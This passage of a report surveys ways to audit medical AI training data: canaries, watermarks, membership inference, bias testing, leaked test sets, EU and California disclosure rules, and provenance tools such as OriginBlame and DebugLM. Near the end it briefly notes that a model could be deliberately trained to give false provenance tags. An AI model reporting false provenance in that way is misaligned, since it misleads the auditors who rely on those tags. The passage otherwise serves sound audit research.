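Canaries are easy to lose in processing. A developer may filter out strings that look like noise, and the grammar correction that Li and colleagues ran on the HealthCareMagic conversations might have altered a canary. HIPAA's Safe Harbor method requires hospitals to remove unique codes, so this kind of canary shouldn't survive proper de-identification. A hospital could instead plant a fictitious note with a randomly chosen but ordinary detail, though this would put false data into records that researchers may use. Canaries also can't show anything about data copied before the owner planted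 them.

Watermarks spread the random choice across a whole text. The owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then generates text that slightly favors green words. A model trained on enough of this text also comes to favor them. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage has 28 green tokens where chance would produce about 9, and the probability of this happening by chance is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. They cite research that detected a watermark in a model even when only 5% of its training text was watermarked. A counselling company can't reword what its clients write, but it could watermark the automated messages it sends them.

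An auditor can use long verbatim extraction as evidence without any preparation. If a model outputs a client's message word for word, the auditor can ask how many other outputs were equally plausible. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. If a 50-token message had just two equally plausible choices at each token, there would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible messages. Even after a million prompts, the chance of an accidental match would be about one in a billion.

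This calculation doesn't work for stock phrases, which have few plausible alternatives, or for prompts that already contain the answer. A match also doesn't show which copy of the message the developer used. Extraction is still the best of the three for someone who discovers a problem afterwards, but it usually fails because a model would almost never reproduce most of its training texts.

### Identifiers already in the data

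Some data already contains random strings that can serve as canaries. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, use strings such as shortened web addresses, cryptocurrency addresses, and the hashes that programmers use to label files. A known procedure produces each kind, so an auditor can generate any number of new strings that look just like the real ones but were never in any corpus.

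For each real identifier, Rossi and colleagues generated 127 alternatives and ranked all 128 by how familiar they seemed to the model. If the developer didn't train on the data, the real identifiers should be spread evenly through the rankings. With 100 identifiers from each source, every test on training data from the Pile and from Dolma, the corpus behind the OLMo models, gave a p-value of 0.0031 or less. All seven tests on held-back data gave p-values above 0.06, so a threshold of 0.01 produced no errors.

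Seven checks are too few to confirm a low false positive rate, since a membership test that was wrong 20% of the time would pass all seven about one time in five. The mathematical argument gives better grounds for confidence, but only if the auditor imitates the identifiers perfectly. Getting the mix of capital and lowercase letters wrong was enough to cause false positives.

This method largely removes the need for known non-members, because the auditor makes them. But a shortened link may appear on hundreds of pages, so a model that recognizes it may have learned it from any of them. The identifiers are strong evidence about a particular dataset only if they appear nowhere else.

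Health data is also a poor fit for the method. Identifiers of this kind are common in computer code but rare in messages to a therapist, and Safe Harbor removes most of the unique codes in medical records. Rossi and colleagues made their own identifiers for a set of mathematics problems by replacing the numbers with new ones that still gave a consistent answer. An auditor might try this with blood pressure readings or drug doses, but some values are much more common than others, and the auditor would have to match those frequencies exactly.

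### P-values for single documents

Niu and colleagues developed a method that uses ordinary documents. The auditor scores a suspect document and n known non-members in the same way, and calculates

p = (1 + number of non-members that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 non-members score at least as high as the suspect document, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. This is the ranking test again, with real documents instead of generated strings. It is valid if the documents are exchangeable, meaning that if the developer didn't train on the suspect document, swapping it with any non-member wouldn't change the odds of any given ranking.

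An auditor with many suspect documents can't flag every one with a p-value below 0.05, because 5% of the non-members would also be flagged. Niu and colleagues correct for this with the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For ten documents and a 10% limit on the expected share of non-members among those flagged, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the three smallest are 0.004, 0.011 and 0.025 and the rest are above 0.1, the procedure flags those three documents.

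The procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged documents that are non-members. The auditor doesn't have to know how common members are, as they would to calculate precision. If members are rare, the procedure usually flags very few documents. However, the 10% limit is an average over many audits. If the developer used none of the documents, up to one audit in ten would still flag something, and every flag would be wrong.

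Niu and colleagues tested the method on a small Llama model that they had fine-tuned for two passes on 89,732 HealthCareMagic records. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found 53% of the members, compared with 29% for the best earlier method they tried. In collections of 30 to 100 records, half of them members, the procedure flagged about 75% of the members and kept false discoveries below 10%. A separate test of whether the developer had used any part of the collection was right every time.

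Pre-training data was much harder to identify. For scientific papers in the corpus of a Pythia model, the procedure flagged only 11% to 13% of the papers even when all of them were members. The test of the whole collection still worked quite well. When half the papers were members, it detected about 75% of collections of 30 papers and all collections of 100. A publisher could therefore have good evidence that a developer used its journals without being able to tell which articles were used.

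These results depend on membership labels, which an outside auditor usually lacks. Niu and colleagues knew which records they had trained on and which they had randomly withheld. Their method uses known members and non-members to learn how to combine the scores, and further non-members to calculate the p-values. They suggest that an auditor might get the labels from the developer or, failing that, use texts written after the model's release as non-members. Using later texts brings back the differences that blind tests exploit. The HealthCareMagic conversations have been public since 2023, so an auditor of a real chatbot couldn't assume that any of them were non-members.

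The method's guarantees weaken as the non-members become less suitable. Niu and colleagues prove that if the scores depart from exchangeability by δ, the false positive and false discovery rates can rise by up to δ. They saw this happen when they used more non-members with long answers. In collections where 10% of records were members, the false discovery rate rose above the 10% limit. An outsider who doesn't know how the developer chose its data has no reliable way to measure δ.

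### Correcting for different non-members

If the only available non-members differ from the training data, an auditor might try to correct the non-members' scores. Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this in *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining*. They learn how a non-member's score depends on its content, then predict what scores non-members would have if they resembled the training data. They estimate the prediction's possible error by trying the method on the non-members they have, and adjust the result to be more cautious.

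One measure of leakage, μ, is zero if nobody could tell from the model's behavior whether a record was in the training data. In an experiment on images, researchers estimated μ at 0.76 with properly matched non-members and 1.51 with non-members whose brightness they had changed. Correcting for this difference lowered the estimate to 0.42. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on arXiv papers from February 2023 and used papers from February 2026 as non-members. The corrected estimates were 1.37 and 1.39, close to the 1.49 from matched papers.

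The correction works only if records with similar content would get similar scores in both groups, and if the practice errors are at least as large as the real one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong and may be hard to verify. Their method also needs a list of known members, because it estimates how much a model leaks about its training data. A developer could use it to check its own model, but a client who wants to know whether her messages were in the corpus can't provide that list.

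### Developers who rephrase the data

A fair comparison group may not be enough if the developer changed the text before training. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) imagine a court case where the accused developer may have rewritten its data. The prosecutor has the original text and access to the model, but the judge can't see the corpus. The researchers had language models paraphrase texts from five sources while keeping the meaning, then fine-tuned a small Llama model on the result.

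With LoRA, the form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, eight membership tests had average AUCs of 0.66 to 0.69 on the original texts. The averages fell to between 0.56 and 0.60 after paraphrasing, and to between 0.52 and 0.55, which is close to guessing, when the researchers also removed names, numbers and dates. At a false positive rate of 1%, the most effective test, which compares the model with a second one, found 19% of the biomedical papers in their original form, 7% after paraphrasing and 6% after the further removal.

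The models still learned from the rewritten texts. Their answers to questions, as graded by language models, scored an average of 52.8 after training on paraphrases and 49.5 after training on the originals. A developer can therefore paraphrase training data with little loss in performance, and might do so for good reasons, such as protecting patients' privacy. Removing names, numbers and dates without paraphrasing made the membership tests only slightly less effective, so ordinary de-identification alone probably wouldn't prevent them from detecting training.

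Some evidence of training remained after paraphrasing, with the tests still reaching AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 when the researchers had fine-tuned all of the model's parameters. Ertan and colleagues argue that this isn't good enough for a court, because paraphrasing shifts the scores and no fixed threshold stays reliable. Their argument is convincing for a single text but less clearly so for a large collection, which they didn't test, because Niu and colleagues' test of whole collections worked on scientific papers with an AUC of about 0.76 for individual papers.

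*Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* proposes a different response to rephrasing. In its main example, HealthCareMagic suspects a developer of training a model on its conversations. The developer paraphrased them and claims to have used only artificial ones from ChatGPT. A standard membership test wrongly rated the artificial conversations as more likely to be training data, probably because they were simpler and easier to predict. The proposed audit instead has the model generate many conversations and checks whether their content and wording are closer to HealthCareMagic's data than to an independent source. It needs only the model's outputs, and it still identified HealthCareMagic's data after paraphrasing.

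The audit's result depends on which independent source the auditor chooses. A model trained on another clinic's conversations might also resemble HealthCareMagic's data more than ChatGPT's. Also, three of the eight most distinctive words in the clinic's data, "Chat", "Doctor" and "ChatDoctor", probably came from the researchers who prepared the public dataset. These words may show that a developer used the public version, but the clinic wouldn't find them in its own files.

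### Who could use these tests

A patient has the fewest options. She has her own messages but no comparable non-members, and she may see only a chatbot's text, not its token probabilities. If she can get the chatbot to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from her messages that was never public, she has strong evidence that the passage was in the training data. She could also type a random code into her messages now, in case someone trains on them later, but a model is unlikely to learn much from one code in an enormous corpus.

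An app company is in a better position because it can plant canaries in many fictitious accounts and record what it shared. With enough messages, it could test a whole collection, which is easier than testing one message. Most of these tests require token probabilities, though, and a suspected developer may refuse to provide them. The company may also not want to investigate if it sold or gave away the messages itself.

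A hospital that supplies notes under a contract could prepare for a membership test by holding back all the notes of a random tenth of its patients and recording whose notes it sent. It should hold back all of a patient's notes because doctors copy text from one note to the next. If the hospital later suspects that the recipient trained a model without permission, it will have non-members from the same source, and Niu and colleagues' p-values would be much more reliable. The held-back notes must not have reached the developer in some other way, and heavy paraphrasing could still weaken the result.

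A regulator with legal powers could get the comparison that outsiders lack by requiring the developer to provide token probabilities and a list of records randomly withheld from training. It could also simply ask for the corpus and search it. The 2025 US court ruling on Anthropic's use of books for training, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, as Ertan and colleagues point out. A membership test may be more useful earlier, when a regulator is deciding which developers to investigate. A false positive would then lead to an unnecessary request for documents, which is much less serious than a wrong verdict.

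## Testing for bias without knowing who is in the data

A regulator may care less about which records a developer used than about whether the model works equally well for everyone. An auditor can begin testing this without the training data. They need a test set of cases with known answers, labeled with the group each patient belongs to. They then run the model on these cases and compare its error rates across groups.

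Suppose a model that diagnoses skin disease from photographs is right for 95% of light-skinned patients and 85% of dark-skinned patients (invented figures). An auditor can find this gap even if the developer kept no records of the training data, as long as the test set is large enough. If the test set has 20 dark-skinned patients and the model diagnoses 17 correctly, its measured accuracy is 85%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. With 1,000 dark-skinned patients, the margin of error is about two percentage points.

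An auditor can test a chatbot that gives medical advice by inventing patients. The auditor describes the same symptoms twice, changing only the patient's sex or way of writing, and checks whether the advice changes.

Without provenance, an auditor will struggle to explain a performance gap between patient groups or predict which other patients the model will fail. They also can't rule out that the test cases were in the training data.

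### Three causes of the same gap

The skin model's corpus may have had too few photographs of dark skin, in which case adding more should help. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) mentions an algorithm for detecting kidney injury that did worse for women because of a sex imbalance in its training data. The paper presents the STANDING Together recommendations, 29 proposals for documenting and using health datasets.

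Alternatively, the corpus may have had plenty of photographs of dark skin, but with less accurate labels. Adding more photographs labeled the same way would teach the model the same mistakes, so the developer should have the existing labels checked, ideally against biopsies. Alderman and colleagues describe an algorithm that learned to predict patients' need for care from their past health costs. Black patients had historically received too few resources, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

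The model may also have learned to recognize where photographs came from. Suppose most photographs of light skin came from either a cancer clinic, where nearly everyone had melanoma, or a screening program, where almost nobody did. A model that recognized the clinic's camera would diagnose most of these patients correctly without learning much about melanoma. If the photographs of dark skin all came from a third hospital with a mix of sick and healthy patients, recognizing the camera wouldn't help. The model might then be no better at diagnosing light skin than dark skin, and the 95% would be the misleading figure. Collecting photographs of sick and healthy patients from the same places would fix this.

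The error rates alone fit all three explanations, but with a provenance record, the auditor could count the photographs in each group, see who labeled them and how, and check whether the source predicts the diagnosis.

### Labels that hide the gap

Bad labels can also hide a gap. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied SkinCon, a dataset of 3,230 skin photographs in which annotators marked signs such as redness. Among patients with the same disease, the odds that annotators marked redness on dark skin were only 0.17 times the odds on light skin. At that ratio, if they marked redness in half of the light-skinned patients, they would mark it in about 15% of the dark-skinned patients.

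A model trained on SkinCon's labels reproduced the pattern on photographs it hadn't seen, with an odds ratio of 0.25, although it wasn't given the patients' skin type. The researchers also tested whether three methods for finding wrong labels could identify photographs in which SkinCon recorded no redness but a dermatologist's caption mentioned it. The methods had AUCs of 0.48 to 0.65, while a simple guess based on the disease name reached 0.72. Two of the methods flag labels that the trained model disagrees with, which doesn't work well if the model has learned the same omissions.

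The study doesn't prove that the annotators missed redness on dark skin. If they had, then among patients labeled as having no redness, captions should mention it more often for those with dark skin, but the data was too sparse to confirm this. The dermatologists who checked the captions had also seen only the photographs, in which redness is harder to see on dark skin. But if the labels are wrong and the auditor's test set has the same errors, a model that misses redness on dark skin will be scored as correct. So even an audit of outputs depends on knowing where the test labels came from.

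### Recognizing the hospital instead of the disease

Some of the best evidence that models learn to recognize sources comes from the first year of COVID-19, when researchers often got X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from different sources. For *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a typical training set, with 408 positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites and negative ones from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Models trained on this data did well on new X-rays from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

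The researchers then altered images to see what the models relied on. Radiographers put a small marker on an X-ray to show the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the collections. When the researchers pasted in a marker typical of the positive collection, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

This kind of experiment provides stronger evidence than finding traces of the source inside a model. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) points out that a model may encode a detail, such as a patient's race, without using it to make predictions.

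DeGrave and colleagues expected the Spanish data to have fewer shortcuts because its X-rays all came from one region, but models trained on it did just as badly elsewhere. The negative X-rays came from a single hospital, while the positive ones came from a wider range of hospitals and a different period. A record that gave only the region would not have shown this difference.

Testing a model at a new hospital doesn't always expose a shortcut. A model can detect a patient's sex from X-rays, and if infection is more common among men at both the original hospital and the new one, the model can still use sex to help predict infection. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease.

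A 2021 systematic review of 62 papers on COVID-19 imaging models found none of the models fit for clinical use. Sixteen of the papers used X-rays of children aged one to five as the comparison group, usually without mentioning the children's ages. A model could do well on such data by telling children from adults.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares several training methods that discourage a model from using a shortcut the developer already knows about. But methods that make a model ignore an image's source can't help if every positive image came from one place and every negative image from another, because the model would then have to ignore the diagnosis too.

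### Merged datasets and leaked test images

Researchers still merge datasets this way. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) examined the three public collections most often used to train models to find brain tumors in MRI scans. The largest combines three older collections, and its tumor-free scans came from a different source than its scans with tumors.

The researchers trained a simple classifier on file properties alone, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. It separated tumors from healthy scans with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 95.9%. Eight of the nine neural networks they trained on the images scored between 96.5% and 98.9%. The networks received only resized pixels, so they couldn't have used the file properties directly. But pixels also carry traces of their source, so a network's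 high score doesn't show that it learned to recognize tumors.

The same collection comes with an official test set of 1,600 images, and 460 of them had a near copy in the training set. Removing these raised the networks' average score by 0.9 percentage points, which suggests that the networks hadn't gained much from memorizing individual images. The test is still unsound, because the difference between sources remains, as do other images of the same patients. Of the 201 test images that the researchers could trace to a patient, 192 had another image of the same patient in the training set. They could trace these images only because the original release included patient codes, which later copies had dropped.

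Leaked test images could also distort a comparison between groups. Suppose the skin model is 85% accurate for new patients of any skin color, but two-thirds of the light-skinned patients in the test set, and none of the dark-skinned ones, were also in its training data. If the model gets all of those repeated patients right, its measured accuracy for light skin is 2/3 × 100% + 1/3 × 85% = 95%. The auditor would see the original gap of 95% to 85% and might ask for more photographs of dark skin, when the right response is to replace the test set.

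Overlaps like this are common and hard to find afterwards. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, gathered about 565,000 three-dimensional medical scans from 1,034 public datasets and found at least 118,487 duplicate pairs. Removing the duplicates would shrink the collection by only 7.2%. But when they counted the 782 datasets from one repository as a single dataset, 136 of the resulting 253 datasets shared scans with another. An auditor who tests a model on a dataset other than the one it was trained on may therefore still be using some of its training data.

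The researchers' main method, which compares coarse versions of the scans, found fewer than half of the duplicate pairs. Finding the rest took adjustments for particular datasets and tracing by hand. The method's matches were almost always right, but when the researchers checked 4,000 pairs it hadn't flagged, 974 were duplicates. Vangala and colleagues found that a simpler version of the technique wrongly flagged 93% of the test images in a collection of children's chest X-rays with no leaks. The same collection had caused problems in COVID-19 research, but only after someone combined it with X-rays of adults.

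Text has the same problem. As described earlier, researchers have used the HealthCareMagic conversations both to train chatbots and to test them.

### Datasets that don't record skin type

An auditor can't compare groups if the test set doesn't record them. Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2024), in *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets*, identified 54 public datasets in published research. Only three gave patients' skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). One of the three had a single image of type VI, too few to estimate an error rate for that type. According to *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, just 2.1% of images in public datasets had skin type labels.

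Many of these datasets are old, but researchers still rely on them. *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis* reports that datasets from before 2020 remained the main benchmarks in nearly all dermatology AI studies published between 2020 and 2025.

To fill in missing patient details, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, combined 1.1 million images from 29 datasets and trained a model to estimate each patient's skin type, age, sex and region. By their estimate, people with skin types V and VI appear in 5.8% of the images but make up 43.8% of dermatology patients worldwide. Children appear in 3.0% of the images and make up 31.2% of the comparison population.

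The model estimated almost all of the skin types behind the 5.8%. Five dermatologists reviewed 150 cases and agreed with the model more than with one another. This is encouraging, but it also shows that experts can't reliably judge skin type from a photograph. The exact figure is uncertain, but a shortage this large is unlikely to be an artifact of the method.

Even rough figures on who is in the training data help an auditor predict failures. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* describes an algorithm trained mainly on images of East Asian patients that did poorly on White Americans. Anyone who knew the makeup of its training data would have had a reason to test for this before an American clinic used it.

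However, estimating which group people belong to tends to make gaps look smaller. Suppose a model is 95% accurate for light-skinned patients and 85% accurate for dark-skinned patients, and the auditor has equal numbers of each. If software assigns 20% of each group to the wrong one, and its mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the auditor will measure accuracies of 93% and 87%, a gap of six points instead of ten.

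### App users and missing attributes

Data from health apps creates a further problem because it covers only people who chose to use them. The STANDING Together recommendations treat apps as a separate data origin, alongside health care, public health monitoring and research. A counselling app's users are probably younger than psychiatric patients in general, and they need a phone, some privacy and often money.

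Giving older users' messages more weight may not correct for this, because a 75-year-old who types to a therapist on a phone may be healthier and better educated than most people of that age with depression. If the test set comes from the same app, the model could do well on "patients over 70" and still fail in a nursing home. An auditor who knew that the data came from an app would have a reason to test the model in a nursing home.

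De-identification can remove details that an auditor needs. HIPAA's Safe Harbor method lets a hospital keep a patient's sex and race, but a careful hospital may delete them anyway because an unusual combination can identify someone. Alderman and colleagues recommend that dataset curators publish totals instead of individual details when those details would put people at risk.

An auditor can't calculate a model's error rate for each group from dataset totals alone. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test records come from a minority group, and the model gets 100 of the 1,000 wrong. All of the errors could be in the minority group, or none of them, so the group's error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. A hospital could avoid this problem by keeping the individual records private, calculating each group's error rate itself, and giving the auditor only those rates.

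Removing a detail from the records doesn't stop a model from inferring it. In the NYU Langone experiment, a small model could nearly always predict a patient's sex from de-identified notes. Hong and colleagues report that models trained on CommonPool with blurred faces could still classify people's race and gender better than chance. A model might therefore treat two groups differently even when the auditor can no longer tell them apart.

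### Records that someone removed

Provenance records usually describe what a corpus contains but not what its developer discarded. CommonPool's makers dropped about four billion of the images they downloaded, and their table lists only the ones they kept. Alderman and colleagues warn that patients can also disappear from health datasets because they don't fit categories such as "male" and "female".

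Developers of language models commonly filter web text for quality. Suppose a filter drops every page that contains certain obscene words, and so removes a forum where people describe sexually transmitted infections in slang. The corpus might still have thousands of hospital web pages about the same infections, so an auditor searching by topic would find no shortage. A chatbot trained on this corpus could answer a question phrased in medical language but misunderstand the same question in slang. An auditor could discover this by testing slang, but might not think to do so without a log of the dropped pages.

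If a filter removes only part of a group's text, the developer can give the rest more weight. For example, if one message in four survives, each can count four times. This works only if the surviving messages resemble the ones that were removed, and it can't be done if the filter removed all of the group's text.

*Beyond survivorship bias* (Dunn and Beltran, 2026) examines missing data in drug discovery. Chemists have long rejected some compounds as probably unsafe before testing them, so the data used to train safety models has few or no results for those compounds. AI systems that design drugs now propose similar compounds. A safety model's test score won't show that the model lacks evidence about them, because the test data lacks them too. Dunn and Beltran want companies to document why results are missing, since a compound that chemists abandoned over a safety concern is different from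 one they couldn't make or didn't think would sell. They call this history "exclusion provenance".

### When testing the outputs is enough

One objection is that someone deciding whether to use a model needs to know how well it works, not why. A hospital considering the skin model could test it on its own recent patients, using biopsy results as the correct answers. If 85% accuracy for dark-skinned patients is too low, the hospital can reject the model without knowing the cause. If the model is accurate enough for everyone, an unbalanced corpus is no reason to reject it. The hospital would still have reason to test the model even if the corpus were perfectly balanced.

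This seems right for a model with a narrow task in one place, if the hospital has enough patients in each group and reliable diagnoses. Using recent patients largely solves the problem of leaked test cases, because the developer can't have trained on photographs that didn't exist yet. Dunn and Beltran accept a similar limit on their proposal. They see no need for extra provenance requirements where existing checks provide enough evidence and no earlier safeguard has been removed without a replacement.

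However, the hospital's result may not last. If the model relies on a quirk of the hospital's cameras, its accuracy could fall when the hospital buys new ones, and nobody would know until someone repeated the test. The hospital can also reject the model without knowing what caused a gap, but the developer needs to know the cause to fix it.

The objection is weakest for general-purpose models, which people use in far more situations than anyone can test. Ten age groups, two sexes, six skin types and 100 diseases make 12,000 combinations. Testing 200 patients in each, enough for a margin of error of about five percentage points, would take 2.4 million patients. An auditor has to choose which combinations to test, and a record of who is in the corpus would show which ones have the least training data.

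## What records of origin, disclosure laws and deletion orders can repair

More detailed provenance records let auditors answer more questions. A developer can list its main sources, document each dataset, give every record an identifier, or let auditors search the whole corpus. The more detailed options cost more and reveal more about the developer's methods, and sometimes about the people in the data. The disclosure laws now in force in the European Union and California require little more than the list of sources.

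### The EU's public summaries

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, including fine-tuning data. The rule has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The office can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains that supplied the most content, which for a big company means the top 10%. They can give the amount of text as one of three broad ranges, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens".

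The rules for privately obtained data are much looser. A developer that gets a dataset from a data broker has to name the dataset only if it is already publicly known, and can otherwise describe it in general terms. If a developer quietly bought a counselling app's messages, it would not have to name the app. The Commission wanted to protect trade secrets, but this lets developers avoid naming the sources that outsiders are least likely to discover.

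OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a developer may publish. OpenAI names only one dataset, Common Crawl, and doesn't say which versions it used. Where the template calls for domain names, OpenAI lists types of site, such as "document-hosting and sharing services". It describes its private datasets as "data spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts".

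The template also asks for the latest date of data collection. With a firm date, auditors could use text written after it as the known non-members that membership tests need. OpenAI answered that it collected "some data" no later than August 6, 2026, which leaves open when it collected the rest.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has been grading these summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those that used Common Crawl hadn't said which version. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80 summaries, plus 46 models that AIAL thinks should have one but apparently don't. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Pleias, a small French company, got an A+ for both,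 so it is possible to fill in the template well. The AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) counts 12 topics that a developer has to address, including the sources or owners of the datasets, when the developer collected them, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information. The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

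AB 2013 also applies to companies that substantially modify an AI system, for example by fine-tuning it. The law firm Goodwin (2026) advises companies that materially modify other developers' models to check whether the law covers them. It might cover Talkspace, since Talkspace built its chatbot on top of other companies' models.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in one short page. OpenAI says that some of its data "may include" personal information. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) is similarly general about sources, describing them as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets".

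OpenAI's two disclosures are also hard to reconcile. On the California page, the company says it started collecting data in about 2018, but in the EU summary it says its crawled data dates from about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. Both could be true if the oldest pages came from someone else's crawl, such as Common Crawl's, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in either document.

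xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. A federal judge refused to suspend it in March 2026, and xAI appealed. The appeals court heard arguments on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, so developers still have to comply.

### What a list of sources can answer

Neither law would tell a counselling client whether a developer trained on her messages. Even a full list of crawled domains would show only that the developer had visited a forum, not which posts it kept after filtering. An auditor checking for memorization could compare a model's outputs with the listed public datasets, but would need to know which versions the developer used. GPT-6 Astra's summary gives a bias auditor little more than the statement that its data has "strong English coverage".

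Researchers argue in their brief in the xAI case that undisclosed training data can hide personal information and benchmark contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). They are right, but a one-page summary of the training data can hide both just as well.

An auditor can still use the summaries to decide which companies to question next, for example if a developer admits to training on its own users' conversations. The summaries also put the developer on record, so if documents later show that one was false, a regulator can treat it as a deceptive statement, as the FTC did with the health apps' privacy promises.

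Catching a false summary of training data usually takes evidence from elsewhere, because even a reader who suspects an omission can't tell from the summary what is missing. In a copyright case against Meta, the company disclosed that it had trained on nine magazine issues published over a 17-year period. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

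People can also ask companies about their personal data. Researchers at two California universities sent such requests to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. None of the replies addressed the question about training data, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*. The companies may have been unwilling to answer, but a developer without record-level provenance may also be unable to.

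### Documentation for each dataset

Besides listing sources, a document for each dataset can give the number of patients in each group, who labeled the data, how it was de-identified, and which records a filter removed. These details help most with bias, because they can show why a model does worse for one group.

Such documents can go out of date, which is why Ojewale and colleagues propose a running log, or audit trail, that links each dataset version to the training runs that used it and to the people who approved them. In one of their hypothetical cases, a hospital uses an assistant to draft doctors' notes. After several patients miss follow-up care, the hospital has to find out which version was in use and how well its training data covered different areas of medicine. In many organizations that information is spread across emails, vendors' documents and engineers' tools.

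The log also has to be tamper-evident, so that nobody can quietly rewrite it after a complaint. A common method is to include in each entry a hash of the previous entry. If someone changes the tenth entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the eleventh. The company could still recalculate every later hash, so it should regularly deposit the latest one with an outsider. None of this stops a company from making a false entry in the first place.

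### Following each record with OriginBlame

To find one client's messages in a corpus, a developer needs a link from each record to the person it came from. This link usually disappears when software converts text to tokens and packs them into large files. Xue (2026), in *OriginBlame*, presents a tool that preserves it:

1. The developer registers each author, and the tool computes an identifier by hashing the author's name and email address.
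2. The developer registers each source file with its authors, license and year.
3. Whenever the developer's software writes a training record, the tool stores a hash of the record and a link to its source.
4. During tokenization, the tool notes how many tokens each document produced, in order.
5. If an author withdraws, the developer marks that author as revoked, and the tool lists every record and range of tokens linked to them.

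The fourth step makes it possible to find a document in a packed file without labeling every token. If the first three messages in a file produce 40, 25 and 60 tokens, the third takes up tokens 66 to 125.

Xue tested OriginBlame on 219,555 Chinese Wikipedia pages with 482,543 contributors. In a sample of 10,000 pages, one contributor had worked on 99, so deleting the whole sample to honor that contributor's withdrawal would have removed 101 times as much as necessary. InternetArchiveBot, a program that repairs broken links, had edited 7,953 of the pages, so deleting everything would have removed only 1.3 times as much as necessary. But honoring the bot's withdrawal would still remove almost 80% of the sample, nearly all of it written by other people. Medical records could raise the same problem, since the record of a therapy session has two authors and may describe a third person.

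If someone edits a record after OriginBlame has hashed it, the hash no longer matches, so the tool looks for an old record with a similar meaning and copies its source. Xue tested this by editing 10% of the lines in a dataset, deleting 5% and adding 5% new ones, and reports that the tool restored the links for 96% to 98% of lines. But deleting 5% of 100,000 lines leaves only about 95,000 original lines, and the tool found a source for 98,043. It therefore seems to have assigned about 3,000 new lines to sources they didn't come from, instead of leaving their source blank.

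The tool's biggest limit is that developers can't use it to add provenance to an existing dataset. It also relies on the source to record who wrote the text, as Wikipedia's edit histories do. If a forum page quoted someone's therapy session, the tool would list the person who posted the page as the author.

### Tagging a model's answers with DebugLM

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, tried to store provenance in the model itself. They gave each training dataset a tag and trained the model on every example in two forms. One was an ordinary question and answer. The other added a debug marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. If a developer later adds the marker to a question, the model outputs its answer, followed by the tag of the dataset it associates with that answer.

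DebugLM was tested with two 8-billion-parameter models and five datasets, one of them from ChatDoctor. On questions held back from training, the models gave the right tag about 96% of the time on average. A much smaller model trained to sort answers by dataset did slightly better, at about 98%. However, when the models had to answer with a single letter, the methods that relied on the answer's text did badly, while DebugLM's tags stayed accurate.

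The models hadn't trained on the test questions, so a correct tag shows that they can recognize which dataset an exchange resembles, not that any particular record caused the answer. If a chatbot said that Anna takes lithium and added the tag for a clinic's notes, it might do the same for a woman whose notes the clinic never had.

Developers can also use the tags to make a model refuse questions related to a certain dataset. In the experiments this worked almost every time, and the models rarely refused questions related to the other datasets. But the model's parameters don't change, so it still has whatever it learned from that dataset. Like OriginBlame, DebugLM has to be in place during training. Mo and colleagues don't know whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources, and they warn that someone could deliberately train a model to give false tags.

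### Searching an open corpus
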